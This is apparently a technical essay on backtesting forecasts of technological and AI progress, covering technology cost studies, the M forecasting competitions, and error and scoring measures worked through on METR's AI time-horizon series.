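The 13 technologies Farmer and Lafond dropped include crude oil, petrol, corn, refined sugar and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. Their test for improvement used each technology's whole history, including the years the backtest treats as the future. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which costs would still show a significant decline by 1990.

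This selection makes the drift forecast look better than it otherwise would, especially against the no-change forecast, because it removes series in which a decline stopped or reversed, which is where extending the decline would have done worst. Even with this selection, actual progress at long lead times tended to be slightly slower than predicted, though this bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead.

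The selection should affect the error formula less, because the formula doesn't contain the growth rate and also holds for a random walk without drift. Farmer and Lafond found the same pattern when they repeated their analysis on random halves of the data, but they drew the halves from the 53 technologies that had passed the test, so this check cannot show what the missing 13 would have changed. A backtest on AI benchmarks has the same problem if it includes only benchmarks on which models eventually improved.

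### Forecasts that start from the trend line

Nagy and colleagues had used much of the same data to compare six formulas for the cost of a technology. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time, while under Wright's law it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A third formula uses annual production, and the other three combine these ideas or add a delay.

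Their 62 series each had 10 to 39 yearly values. From each origin, they fitted every formula by least squares to all the earlier data and measured the error as the absolute difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs. They modelled the square root of this error as a linear function of lead time, with adjustments for each technology and for the correlation between overlapping forecasts.

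The square root of the error started high and rose by about 0.025 a year. This does not mean the error itself grew by 2.5% a year. If the root started at 0.3, for example, the error would be 0.09 in logarithms. Ten years later the root would be 0.55 and the error 0.30, more than three times as large.

The high starting error is expected, because the forecasts start on the trend line and the latest value is often some way off it. Farmer and Lafond say that this made Nagy and colleagues' forecasts less accurate on average at short lead times, and that Nagy and colleagues needed ad hoc assumptions to pool errors from different lead times. Farmer and Lafond's own formula is simpler to apply, because it predicts the error from only K̂, m and the lead time. Trend regression can still be useful at long lead times, because the slope then matters more than the starting point, and both methods have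 to estimate the slope.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts in Nagy and colleagues' test, but Moore's law was close behind. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, so a result on a few series may depend more on which series the tester picked than on which method was better.

### Later work on technology costs

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress*, by Lafond, Farmer and five co-authors, compares experience curves (Wright's law) with the random walk on 51 products and technologies. The two methods were similarly accurate, even though the experience curves used actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would not have.

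If production grows at a constant rate, predicting cost from production is equivalent to predicting it from time. Wright's law can do better than a time trend only if production growth varies a lot, which helps separate the effect of production from the effect of time. In most of the data, production grew along a smooth exponential. Forecasting AI capability from training compute instead of the date would raise the same problem, since compute has also grown at a fairly steady exponential rate. Such a model could still help predict what would happen if compute growth slowed, provided that compute really causes the improvement.

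Lafond (2025), in *Forecasting technological progress*, reviews about a decade of this work at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking on time-series models of performance curves, which track how a technology's cost or performance changes. The chapter also covers the spread of technologies and networks of patents.

Other tests found a bias opposite to that of Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts. According to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a 2021 comparison of expert forecasts and models based on Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies found that all the methods tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, a doctoral thesis that Lafond and Farmer co-supervised, Wagenvoort (2026) also notes that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies most important for cutting emissions. Selection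 may explain part of this, because a technology that improves faster than expected is more likely to become important. Wagenvoort also identifies biases in the usual ways of fitting S-shaped curves and develops a forecasting method that uses regularities in how past technologies spread.

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts were slightly too fast and the energy forecasts were too slow, so these results give no general bias correction for trend forecasts of AI progress.

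### Forecasting the worked series

The table shows the rules' forecasts of METR's time horizons, in minutes, from the three forecast origins. Each forecast is for the release date of the next model in the series. The last row gives the values METR later measured.

| Rule | o3, from 24 February 2025 | GPT-5, from 16 April 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, from 7 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 | 121 | 214 |
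| Doubling every 212 days from the last record | 71 | 175 | 306 |
| Drift since GPT-4 | 74 | 204 | 357 |
| Trend regression on all records | 74 | 157 | 294 |
| Regression on the past 12 months | none | 572 | 504 |
| METR's estimate | 121 | 214 | 320 |

The drift forecast for GPT-5's time horizon is 204 minutes. From GPT-4 to o3, the horizon rose from 3.5 to 121 minutes, which is 5.11 doublings in 764 days, or one every 149.5 days. GPT-5 came out 113 days after o3, enough time for 0.756 doublings at that pace, and 121 × 2^0.756 is 204.

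The 212-day rule uses the pace of about seven months that METR reported in March 2025, after the first origin. METR included Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the estimate. The rule also combines a growth rate from the old task set with time horizons from the new one.

At the first origin, the regression and the drift forecast are identical because both pass through the only two data points. At the second, the regression starts about a fifth lower than the drift forecast, because the regression line is at 96 minutes on o3's release date and METR's estimate is 121. The regression also starts lower at the third origin, where the line is at 179 minutes for GPT-5, compared with 214.

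The regression on the past 12 months shows the risk of a very short window. At the first origin, the window contains only Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so no line can be fitted. At the second, it contains two models released 51 days apart, whose time horizons imply a doubling every 50 days. Extending that pace for another 113 days gives a forecast of 572 minutes. At the third origin, with three models, the implied doubling time is 95 days, and the forecast is still much higher than those from the other rules. A damped trend with the drift slope would fall between the no-change and drift forecasts, but five records are too few to estimate the damping parameter φ.

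At lead times of two to four months, the value a forecast starts from matters much more than its slope. The drift forecast for o3 extends a 713-day slope by just 51 days, so replacing GPT-4's estimate with either end of METR's 95% interval changes the forecast only slightly, to 70 or 78 minutes. Doing the same for Claude 3.7 Sonnet changes it to 37 or 135 minutes.

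## What the M forecasting competitions found about simple and complex methods

The forecasting rules in the previous section have very few parameters. Since 1982, the M competitions have compared rules like these with much more complex methods. The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised these public contests with changing teams. In most of them, the organisers collect many real series and hide the last part of each. Competitors forecast the hidden values from the rest, and the organisers score every method in the same way.

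Each series has only one forecast origin, but the chance conditions at that date partly cancel out over a thousand series.

### The first three competitions

In 1979, Makridakis and Michèle Hibon reported that simple methods had forecast 111 series at least as accurately as sophisticated ones. Even a no-change forecast with a seasonal adjustment slightly beat the Box-Jenkins method, in which an analyst studies each series and picks an equation that links each value to earlier values and shocks. Many statisticians disputed the result. Some suggested that experts run the methods, because one person had run them all.

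*The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) describes the first M competition, in which experts ran 24 methods on up to 1,001 series from companies, industries, national economies and population statistics. The organisers hid the last 6 values of each yearly series, the last 8 of each quarterly one and the last 18 of each monthly one. The Box-Jenkins method took more than an hour per series, so the expert using it forecast only a sample of 111.

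The main finding was that sophisticated methods were not necessarily more accurate than simple ones. This does not mean that simple methods are better. The organisers compared the leading methods with simple exponential smoothing, which forecasts a weighted average of past values, with more weight on recent ones. Across all the series, none of the leading methods had an average rank that differed statistically significantly from that of simple exponential smoothing.

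The methods did perform differently within groups of series. On yearly data, Holt's method, which adds a trend to exponential smoothing, ranked about one place higher among 21 methods than exponential smoothing without a trend. On monthly data it ranked slightly lower. Makridakis and colleagues suggested that sophisticated methods lose their advantage when a series is very random, as monthly and company data tend to be. They also thought that some of these methods extrapolated too much trend.

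Accuracy depended more on the series than on the method. On 33 series from companies, one complex method had an average error of 13.7% and another 18.4%. On 35 series about national economies, the first had an average error of 18.2% and the second 11.2%. Nagy and colleagues later found a similar result for technology costs.

A simple average of six methods was more accurate overall than any of the six alone, which later competitions confirmed many times.

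The M2 competition, published in 1993, had only 29 series, 23 from four companies and six describing the economy. But it was a genuine out-of-sample test, with forecasts submitted in 1987 and 1988. Forecasters could question the companies and use their own judgement, but their adjustments did not improve on the purely statistical forecasts. The organisers found much the same as in 1982.

M3 returned to hidden test data, with 3,003 series and 24 methods. *The M3-Competition* (Makridakis and Hibon, 2000) again reached conclusions similar to those of the earlier contests. The Theta method won, and it amounts to simple exponential smoothing plus a trend with half the slope of a fitted line. *The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020) reports that Theta beat the seasonally adjusted no-change forecast by 2.46 points of percentage error, simple exponential smoothing by 1.31 and Box-Jenkins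 by 1.

### How M4 and M5 changed the result

Complex methods won both of the next two competitions, by growing margins.

| Competition | Series | Most accurate entry | Simple benchmark | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 (2000) | 3,003 | Theta | Average of three kinds of exponential smoothing | about 4% |
| M4 (2018) | 100,000 | Hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network | The same average | 9.4% |
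| M5 (2020) | 42,840 | Average of decision-tree models | Exponential smoothing of each product's sales | 22.4% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because M5 used different data, a different score and a different benchmark.

In M4, Slawek Smyl of Uber won with a method that combined exponential smoothing with a neural network. Sixteen methods beat the benchmark, by an average of 4.49% according to Makridakis and Petropoulos. The runner-up was a weighted average of seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method, with weights chosen by another machine-learning algorithm. According to the University of Nicosia, where Makridakis worked, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical approaches.

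None of the six pure machine learning entries in M4 beat the benchmark, and only one beat the seasonally adjusted no-change forecast. A hybrid method won, but *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) notes that the top two methods were about as accurate as a simple median of four statistical methods.

Two years later, machine learning methods took the top places in M5. The data were daily sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores, along with totals by department, store and state. Teams started with 1,913 days of data, received 28 more before the final round, and then forecast the next 28 days. The winner, a South Korean undergraduate with little forecasting experience, trained 220 models, each made of many small decision trees, and averaged six of them to forecast each series.

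His models used cross-learning, in which one model learns from many series at once. Hewamalage and colleagues call such models global, and models fitted to a single series local. A global model can learn from thousands of products how sales respond to a holiday, even if one product has been on sale for only a few months. M4's top two methods had also used cross-learning, but M4's series were mostly unrelated and covered different dates, whereas M5's series shared dates and shops.

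The M5 margin overstates the effect of complexity alone, because the winning models also used prices, promotions and special events, which the simple benchmark did not. When the organisers added promotions and events to another version of exponential smoothing, its error fell by about 6%.

The gains also depended on how noisy the series were. The top 50 teams beat the benchmark by an average of 40% on total sales but by about 3% on sales of individual products. Product sales contain many zeros and little trend, so even the best methods had little pattern to use. The winner came 13th by average rank across all series because the official score gave more weight to products that brought in more money.

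Only 415 of the 5,507 teams, or 7.5%, beat the benchmark, a simple method based on exponential smoothing, and fewer than half beat the no-change forecast. If every team had chosen its best submission, 672 would have beaten the benchmark. Makridakis and colleagues think that misleading scores in the teams' own tests led many teams to choose the wrong submission. Forecasters with a short AI series have far less data for choosing between models.

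M6 ran for twelve months from February 2022 and covered the returns of 50 American shares and 50 exchange-traded funds. It was also a genuine out-of-sample test, in a domain where simple forecasts are very hard to beat. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that when a series is a random walk without drift, the no-change forecast is the best one in theory, and any method that beats it does so by luck. Share prices come close to being such a series.

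### The dispute over complexity

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong reviewed comparisons of simple and complex methods in 2015 and concluded that "no matter what type of forecasting methods used, complexity harms accuracy". Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues cite M5 as evidence against this in *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions’ winners* (2022).

Alroomi and colleagues were not sure that machine learning's success in M5 would be repeated, because every M competition has had a different winner. They sent a survey to 73 forecasting experts, and 17 answered. Most respondents did not think the success was a coincidence, but the most common explanation was the particular dataset. One expert the team interviewed pointed to cross-learning. The sample is small, and the experts were explaining a result they already knew. Alroomi and colleagues suggest that competitors explain in advance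 why their method should work on the data, because otherwise nobody can tell how far a win will generalise.

The M4 and M5 results show that Green and Armstrong's claim is not a universal rule. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that complexity tends to harm accuracy when a forecaster has to estimate all of a method's parameters from one short series. The M4 hybrid and the M5 models learned much of what they needed from other series.

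### Why simple methods do well on short series

Estimating a parameter from the data adds some error to the forecast, so including the parameter is worthwhile only if leaving it out would add more. This trade-off is easy to calculate for the drift and no-change forecasts, which differ by one parameter, the average yearly change. On Farmer and Lafond's random walk, the drift forecast has an average squared error of K²(L + L²/m), where K is the size of the yearly shocks, L is the lead time in years and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The no-change forecast has an average squared error of K²L + L²μ², where the second term is the error from leaving out the true yearly drift μ. The drift forecast therefore has the lower average squared error only if |μ|/K is greater than 1/√m.

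The lead time cancels out. If a company's sales grow by 2% a year and fluctuate by 10%, the ratio |μ|/K is 0.2, and the drift forecast is better on average only with more than 25 yearly changes. With fewer, the no-change forecast is better, even though the growth is real. This helps explain why no-change forecasts did well in the early competitions.

METR's time horizons have grown by about 1.2 a year in natural logarithms, and extending the pattern in Farmer and Lafond's technologies suggests yearly shocks of about 0.9. The ratio of growth to shock size is then about 1.3, so even one yearly change would be enough to justify including the drift. The shock size is a rough guess, but growth would have to be much slower or much noisier for the no-change forecast to be about as accurate.

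Suppose a forecaster adds a parameter for how fast growth is speeding up. The forecast at lead time L includes that estimate multiplied by L²/2, so the estimate's error adds to the average squared error in proportion to L⁴. A small error in the acceleration may not matter over six months, but it can dominate the forecast over three years. An analyst who fits an accelerating curve to METR's data therefore needs much stronger evidence than one who fits a straight line in logarithms.

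### How much of the trend to use

A forecaster can also include only part of the estimated drift. If the forecast uses a fraction c of it, the error from the drift is L²[(1 − c)²μ² + c²K²/m]. The first term is the cost of leaving out some of the real growth, and the second is the cost of the estimation error that remains. The sum is smallest when

c = μ²/(μ² + K²/m).

For the company with 2% growth and ten yearly changes, c is about 0.29, so the best forecast uses less than a third of the measured trend. The Theta method always uses half the slope of its fitted line, which is a reasonable compromise when nobody knows the true ratio. For METR's time horizons, with six yearly changes and the same rough figures as before, c is about 0.91, so estimation error is a weak reason to damp the METR trend.

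Growth may still slow because developers run short of money, chips or data. The formula assumes a constant drift, so it doesn't account for this possibility, but a damped trend can. An analyst can't use the M competitions to decide how much to damp an AI trend, because the right amount depends on the chance of a slowdown in AI.

More data do not always help as much as the formula implies. In preliminary work on the 1982 data, Makridakis and colleagues found no evidence that methods did relatively better on longer series. One possible reason is that old values describe conditions that have since changed, which may also be true of METR's time horizons from before 2024.

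### Averaging several forecasts

Averaging forecasts reduces error when they make different mistakes. If two unbiased forecasts have the same error variance σ² and their errors have correlation ρ, the error variance of their average is σ²(1 + ρ)/2. The typical error (the square root of the variance) falls by about 13% when the correlation is 0.5, but by only 2.5% when it is 0.9. The review *Forecasting* therefore recommends combining diverse methods. It also describes exponential smoothing as a valuable member of a combination because it is less prone to overfitting than complex methods.

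Combined forecasts usually do best with equal weights. In 1982, the organisers also tried a weighted average based on how the methods' errors had varied and moved together in the past. It did well, but not as well as the simple average. A forecaster has to estimate unequal weights, which brings back the problem of too many parameters. The M4 runner-up could learn its weights because it had 100,000 series. In M5, where data were also plentiful, the first three teams all used equal weights.

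In the worked series of METR time horizons, the drift forecast and the trend regression on all records are natural candidates for averaging. For GPT-5, they gave 204 and 157 minutes, and averaging them in logarithms gives 179. METR's estimate was 214, so both forecasts were too low and the average was worse than the drift forecast alone. For Claude Opus 4.5, the forecasts were 357 and 294 minutes. Their average, 324, was very close to METR's estimate of 320 because one forecast was too high and the other too low.

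Two forecasts are too few to establish that averaging works for this series. Its main limitation here is that both methods assume a constant growth rate and use the same few measurements, so their errors are likely to be closely correlated. Averaging several trend lines through the same METR data will not protect an analyst against a change in the trend. Including a forecast based on something else, such as planned spending on training compute, would help more.

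### Pretrained forecasting models

Some developers have extended cross-learning beyond a single dataset. Pretrained forecasting models, such as Amazon's Chronos-2 (2025), learn from a large collection of series and can then forecast a new one without being fitted to it. This is attractive for short series because the forecaster does not have to estimate parameters from a handful of points.

A forecasting model trained on public data collections is difficult to backtest fairly on M4. The M4 data are free to download, including the values that the organisers once hid, so the training collections may contain them. If they do, a good score may partly reflect memorisation. The tester has to know exactly which series the developer used, and a list of dataset names may not be enough, because the same economic series often appears in several collections.

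Removing the test series from the training data does not fully solve the problem. If a model is trained on other series up to 2024, its training data includes the changes in sales, travel and employment during the pandemic. This gives it an advantage in a backtest with a 2019 origin that no forecaster had at the time. Splitting the test series by date, as the tester would for a trend line, does not remove this advantage. All of the model's training data must end before the forecast origin.

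This leaves very little AI data to test on. If a model's training data ended in June 2025, only GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in the worked series would be a fair test. In a rolling-origin test, the tester would also have to retrain the large model for every origin.

### What applies to AI series

The M competitions set minimum lengths that many AI series would not meet. M3 required at least 14 values for a yearly series, 16 for a quarterly one and 48 for a monthly one. M4 required 13, 16 and 42. METR's data start in 2019, so they cover about half the required number of years.

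None of the M competitions focused on a technology whose performance multiplies several times a year. M3 and M4 drew on companies, industries, national economies, finance and population, with a small "other" category. M5 covered one retailer, and Makridakis and colleagues caution that findings from such a specific dataset generalise beyond its field only in broad terms.

Steep growth can also make the methods that did best fail. Hewamalage and colleagues show that machine-learning models that predict each value from earlier ones can barely forecast beyond the range of their training data unless forecasters transform the series first. A decision tree predicts averages of its training values, so a tree trained on time horizons of up to 100 minutes will not forecast 300. Training on the changes from one value to the next avoids this. This step is essential for a series of AI records because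 almost every outcome of interest lies outside the past range.

Cross-learning is the M5 lesson with the most obvious appeal for AI, because many benchmarks measure related abilities. But the M5 teams had up to 58 million daily sales figures, while Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores. Benchmark scores also cannot exceed 100%, whereas sales and economic output have no fixed limit. A damped trend eventually levels off, but it may do so above 100%.

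A percentage margin in the M competitions is an average over thousands of series, so it gives little guidance about any single one. The M4 winner's 9.4% lead was measurable because it was averaged over 100,000 series. The worked series has noisy estimates and only three forecasts. A test that small could detect a badly wrong method, such as the regression on the past 12 months, but not an improvement as small as the M4 winner's.

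## Scoring the errors: comparable units and stated uncertainty

On an exponential series, raw and squared forecast errors are misleading measures because they give most of the weight to the last few forecasts. Suppose a series doubles at every step and a method's forecasts are always 25% too low. Over ten steps, the last forecast accounts for about half of the total raw error and about three-quarters of the total squared error, even though every forecast was off by the same percentage.

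The drift forecasts in the worked series show the same problem. Their errors were similar in minutes, 47 for o3's time horizon and 37 for Claude Opus 4.5's, but the o3 forecast was 39% too low and the Claude Opus 4.5 forecast was only 12% too high.

Dividing the absolute error by the outcome gives the percentage error, |x − f|/x, where x is the outcome and f is the forecast. This makes errors on early and late forecasts comparable, but it gives overestimates a larger error than underestimates by the same factor. A forecast of twice the outcome has an error of 100%, while a forecast of half the outcome has an error of 50%. The error has no upper limit for overestimates but stays below 100% for positive forecasts that are too low. Choosing methods by percentage error therefore favours those that underestimate growth.

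Hewamalage and colleagues stress that the best summary of a forecaster's belief depends on the error measure, with the median minimising expected absolute error and the mean minimising expected squared error. Suppose a forecaster's median for next year's best time horizon is 10 hours, with normally distributed uncertainty in its natural logarithm and a standard deviation of 0.9, roughly the size of a yearly shock estimated earlier. The best forecast is then 10 hours for absolute error, 15 hours for squared error and 4.4 hours for percentage error. A tester should therefore choose the measure and tell the forecasters what it is before they make their forecasts.

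### Errors in doublings

For a quantity that grows by multiplication, the natural error is

e = log₂(x/f).

When errors are measured in doublings, an error of 1 means the outcome was twice the forecast, and −1 means it was half. Missing by the same factor gives the same size of error whether the series is at 10 minutes or 10 hours. The mean absolute error in doublings favours forecasting the median outcome, because taking logarithms doesn't change which value is in the middle.

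Some errors in the data also cancel when forecast errors are measured in doublings. METR treats the time people need for each task as exactly known, although it often rests on a few attempts or an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated that a systematic error in these times could shift time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If all the time horizons in the worked series were 2.3 times too long, the errors in doublings would stay the same because forecasts and outcomes would shift together, but the errors in minutes would be 2.3 times too large.

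Hewamalage and colleagues warn that logarithms greatly shrink the errors on series with exponential trends. This matters when costs depend on raw units, as when a company decides how much electricity to buy for its data centres. A tester who asks whether a growth trend continued cares about ratios, so the shrinking does no harm.

Some competitions add 1 to both values before taking logarithms, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. METR's series has no zeros, and adding 1 would distort its small values. A forecast of 1.75 minutes for GPT-4, whose value in the series is 3.5 minutes, is off by one doubling, but adding 1 to both values reduces the error to 0.71 doublings.

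Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so forecasts with the same error in doublings can be wrong about ability by different amounts. All three outcomes in the worked series are above that range, but GPT-4's value, which sets the slope of several forecasts, is inside it.

### Scores with a ceiling

Doublings do not suit a benchmark score that cannot exceed 100%. A model that improves from 90% to 95% has gained only 0.08 doublings, although it has halved its failures. The logit scale handles this by using the odds of success:

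logit(p) = log₂(p/(1 − p)), with error logit(x) − logit(f).

On a base-2 logit scale, an error of 1 means the odds were wrong by a factor of two. The difference between 90% and 95% is 1.08, and the difference between 50% and 55% is 0.29. Near the bottom of the scale, logit errors are almost the same as errors in doublings of the percentage, so 2% and 4% differ by 1.03.

The logit scale also fits Ho and colleagues' S-shaped model of scores, in which the natural-log logit of a score is α(C − D), a linear function of capability C. On a single benchmark, a logit error is therefore proportional to the error in capability.

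The logit scale breaks down at 0% and 100%, where the logits are infinite. Near the top, a single question can have a large effect. On a benchmark of 50 questions, going from 48 to 49 right answers slightly more than doubles the odds. A common remedy is to add half a question to both the right and the wrong answers before calculating the odds. If guessing earns a score g and faulty questions limit the best score to c, the tester can first rescale the score p to (p − g)/(c − g). But c is often unknown until someone audits the questions, so a forecaster at an early origin could not have used it.

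### Measures that compare across series

The table gives the main measures forecasting researchers use to average errors over series with different units. The benchmark in M4 was a no-change forecast with a seasonal adjustment.

| Measure | Formula | What it favours | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| sMAPE (symmetric mean absolute percentage error) | mean of 200·\|x − f\|/(x + f) | small errors as a ratio | cannot exceed 200, so huge errors look alike |
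| MASE (mean absolute scaled error) | mean absolute error, divided by the mean absolute one-step change in the fitting data | the median | uneven dates and long lead times |
| RMSSE (root mean squared scaled error) | square root of the mean squared error divided by the mean squared one-step change in the fitting data | the mean, and avoiding large misses | as MASE, and one outlier can dominate |
| M4's overall weighted average | half of (sMAPE/benchmark's sMAPE + MASE/benchmark's MASE) | doing well on both measures | has the faults of both |
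| Relative mean absolute error | mean absolute error, divided by that of the no-change forecast for the same dates | beating the no-change forecast | needs several forecasts; unstable if the no-change forecast is nearly perfect |

Hewamalage and colleagues criticise sMAPE because it is less symmetric than its name suggests. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 50 scores 67% but a forecast of 150 scores only 40%. This matters less on an exponential series, because forecasts of half and twice the outcome both score 67%. The upper limit of 200% is a more serious fault. A forecast wrong by a factor of 8 scores 156%, and one wrong by a factor of 64 scores only 194%, although it is wrong by twice as many doublings.

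Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed MASE after finding that the measures used in the M and M3 competitions could be infinite, undefined or misleading. They tried the common measures on three ordinary series: one from M3, monthly returns on Disney shares, and sales of a lubricant. All of them except MASE failed because of zeros and repeated values. A MASE of 2 means the average forecast error was about twice the average one-step error of the no-change forecast on the fitting data.

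Hewamalage and colleagues point out that this yardstick is too strict for long lead times, because it uses the no-change forecast's errors only one step ahead. MASE values for different lead times are therefore not comparable. Hyndman and Koehler solve this by measuring the no-change forecast's past errors at the same lead time as the forecast being scored.

### MASE and uneven release dates

MASE also assumes that every step has the same length. In the worked series, the step from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 713 days and the step to o3 took 51. At the second origin, the one-step changes in the fitting data are 4.10 and 1.01 doublings, which average 2.56. The no-change forecast for GPT-5 is wrong by 0.82 doublings, so its scaled error is 0.82/2.56 = 0.32.

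This is the no-change forecast, yet on the usual reading of MASE it is three times as accurate as the no-change forecast. Its score is low because the scale includes almost two years of growth, while the forecast covers less than four months. Over all three origins, the no-change forecast has a MASE of 0.29 in doublings. In minutes its MASE is 1.39, because the latest steps are larger than the early ones. The scale of RMSSE has the same problem, and squaring gives the long gap even more weight.

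Dividing each past change by the number of days it took doesn't make changes over different gaps fully comparable. With steady growth, the expected change is proportional to the length of the gap, but in a random walk without drift, the typical size of a change grows with the square root of the gap. AI series have both growth and shocks, so neither rule is right for every gap.

If the series is long enough, a tester can record the best value so far on regular dates and apply Hyndman and Koehler's solution to those values. With only a handful of records, relative error is simpler because it compares the two methods over the same dates. The tester should average each method's errors before dividing one average by the other. Dividing each error by the matching no-change error fails whenever the record doesn't change, because the no-change error is then zero. Hyndman and Koehler note that such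 ratios have infinite variance even without exact zeros.

To combine several benchmarks, the tester can take the geometric mean of their relative errors. Halving the error on one benchmark then offsets doubling it on another, which isn't true of an ordinary average.

### Scores of the worked series

The table gives the errors in doublings, calculated from the unrounded forecasts. Positive errors mean that the forecast was too low.

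| Rule | o3 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Mean absolute error | Relative to no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.01 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Doubling every 212 days from the last record | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Drift since GPT-4 | 0.72 | 0.07 | −0.16 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Trend regression on all records | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Regression on the past 12 months | none | −1.42 | −0.66 | 1.04 | 1.48 |

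The drift forecast has the smallest average error, typically missing by a factor of about 1.24. The regression on the past 12 months made only two forecasts, so its relative error compares it with the no-change forecast on those two. It is the only rule that did worse than the no-change forecast.

M4's overall weighted average gives almost the same result for the drift forecast. Computed in minutes, its sMAPE is 21% against 54% for the no-change forecast, and its MASE is 0.51 against 1.39. The ratios of its errors to the no-change forecast's average 0.38.

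About three-quarters of the drift forecast's total error comes from o3, whose measured value is uncertain. The forecast's error on o3 is 0.72 doublings, but it would be 0.01 or 1.45 at the two ends of METR's 95% interval. Every rule forecast too low for o3, and the rules based on a long trend did so by nearly the same amount, so the average hides how much the ranking depends on the other two models. A significance test is needed to judge whether differences this small mean anything.

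The average absolute error doesn't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low, so a tester should also report the average signed error. It is 0.38 for the 212-day rule, which was too low every time, and 0.21 for the drift forecast, which was too high once.

### Scoring stated uncertainty

Many forecasts include a range or a full probability distribution, which a tester can also score. The score should be proper, meaning that forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows what can go wrong when a score is improper.

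Gneiting and Raftery tested scoring rules on 16,015 two-day forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast came from five runs of a weather model, and the spread of the runs was too small, since the typical error of their average was 1.55 times the typical spread. They searched for the multiple of the spread that gave the best average score. With four proper scores, the best multiples were between 1.62 and 2.41, which correctly widened the forecasts. With an improper score, the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, the best multiple was 0.05, which removed almost all the uncertainty from forecasts that were already too confident.

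Gneiting and Raftery write their scores so that higher is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that lower is better in most recent work, and the formulas here follow that convention.

**Pinball loss** scores a single quantile. If a forecaster gives r as the value that the outcome has probability q of falling below, the loss is

q(x − r) if x is at least r, and (1 − q)(r − x) if x is below r.

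For a 90% quantile, the pinball loss per unit of error is nine times as large when the outcome is above the forecast as when it is below. For the median, the loss is half the absolute error.

**The interval score** combines two quantiles. For a central interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, it is

(u − l) + (2/α)(l − x) if x is below l, + (2/α)(x − u) if x is above u.

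The interval score is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. The penalty is 2/α times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval, so for an 80% interval, where α is 0.2, it is 10 times that distance.

In the worked series, the drift forecast for o3 was 6.20 in base-2 logarithms of minutes, and the outcome was 6.92. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% interval of 0.5 doublings either way, or 52 to 104 minutes. The interval's width is 1 and the outcome is 0.219 above it, so the score is 1 + 10 × 0.219 = 3.19. A second forecaster gives 1 doubling either way, or 37 to 147 minutes. This interval contains the outcome, so its score is its width, 2.0. Lower scores are better, so the narrow interval, which was overconfident, scores worse.

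**The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS)** uses the whole distribution. If P(y) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most y, then

CRPS = ∫ (P(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy,

where 1{y ≥ x} is 1 for values of y at or above the outcome and 0 below it. At each threshold y, the squared difference is a Brier score, the usual score for a yes-or-no forecast. The CRPS adds up these scores over all thresholds. For a forecast without uncertainty it equals the absolute error, so a tester can compare point forecasts and distributions in the same units. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, it is

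s[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], with z = (x − μ)/s,

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution.

**The log score** is −ln p(x), where p(x) is the forecast density at the outcome. It ignores the probability the forecast gave to nearby values, and it is infinite if the forecast ruled out the outcome. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) bases the choice between the log score and the CRPS on whether such extreme penalties are desirable, since the CRPS can seem lenient. In the weather data, the log score favored the largest spread because of a few cases in which the five runs nearly agreed and were wrong.

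Forecasters of AI progress often publish only a median and one or two ranges. The weighted interval score works for these. With median m and K intervals, it is

[½|x − m| + Σ(αₖ/2) × (interval score of interval k)]/(K + ½),

and it approaches the CRPS as the number of intervals grows, as *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) explains.

Testers often divide a method's average score by a benchmark's to get a skill score. Gneiting and Raftery warn that this generally makes a proper score improper, meaning that a forecaster can sometimes expect a better score by misstating a belief. For one such skill score, this benefit shrinks as independent forecasts accumulate, but an AI backtest has few of them. Reporting both average scores and the difference between them is safer.

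### Why a few forecasts cannot show calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if outcomes happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. Coverage, the simplest check, is the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast intervals. It should be about 80% for 80% intervals.

Coverage alone is easy to manipulate. A forecaster could give extremely wide intervals four times out of five and extremely narrow ones the fifth time, and reach 80% coverage. Gneiting and Raftery compared three kinds of 95% interval on 100,000 simulated forecasts, and all three covered about 95% of the outcomes. The kind with the smallest average width shrank to a single point when the outcome was most uncertain. Its interval score was 10.64, worse than the 9.55 for intervals that followed the true uncertainty.

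Coverage is also nearly uninformative when there are few forecasts. The table applies the two intervals from the o3 example to all three drift forecasts. The CRPS and log score are calculated assuming normal distributions with the same 80% intervals.

| Score | ±0.5, o3 only | ±1, o3 only | ±0.5, all three | ±1, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval score | 3.19 | 2.00 | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| CRPS | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
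| Log score | 1.67 | 1.10 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
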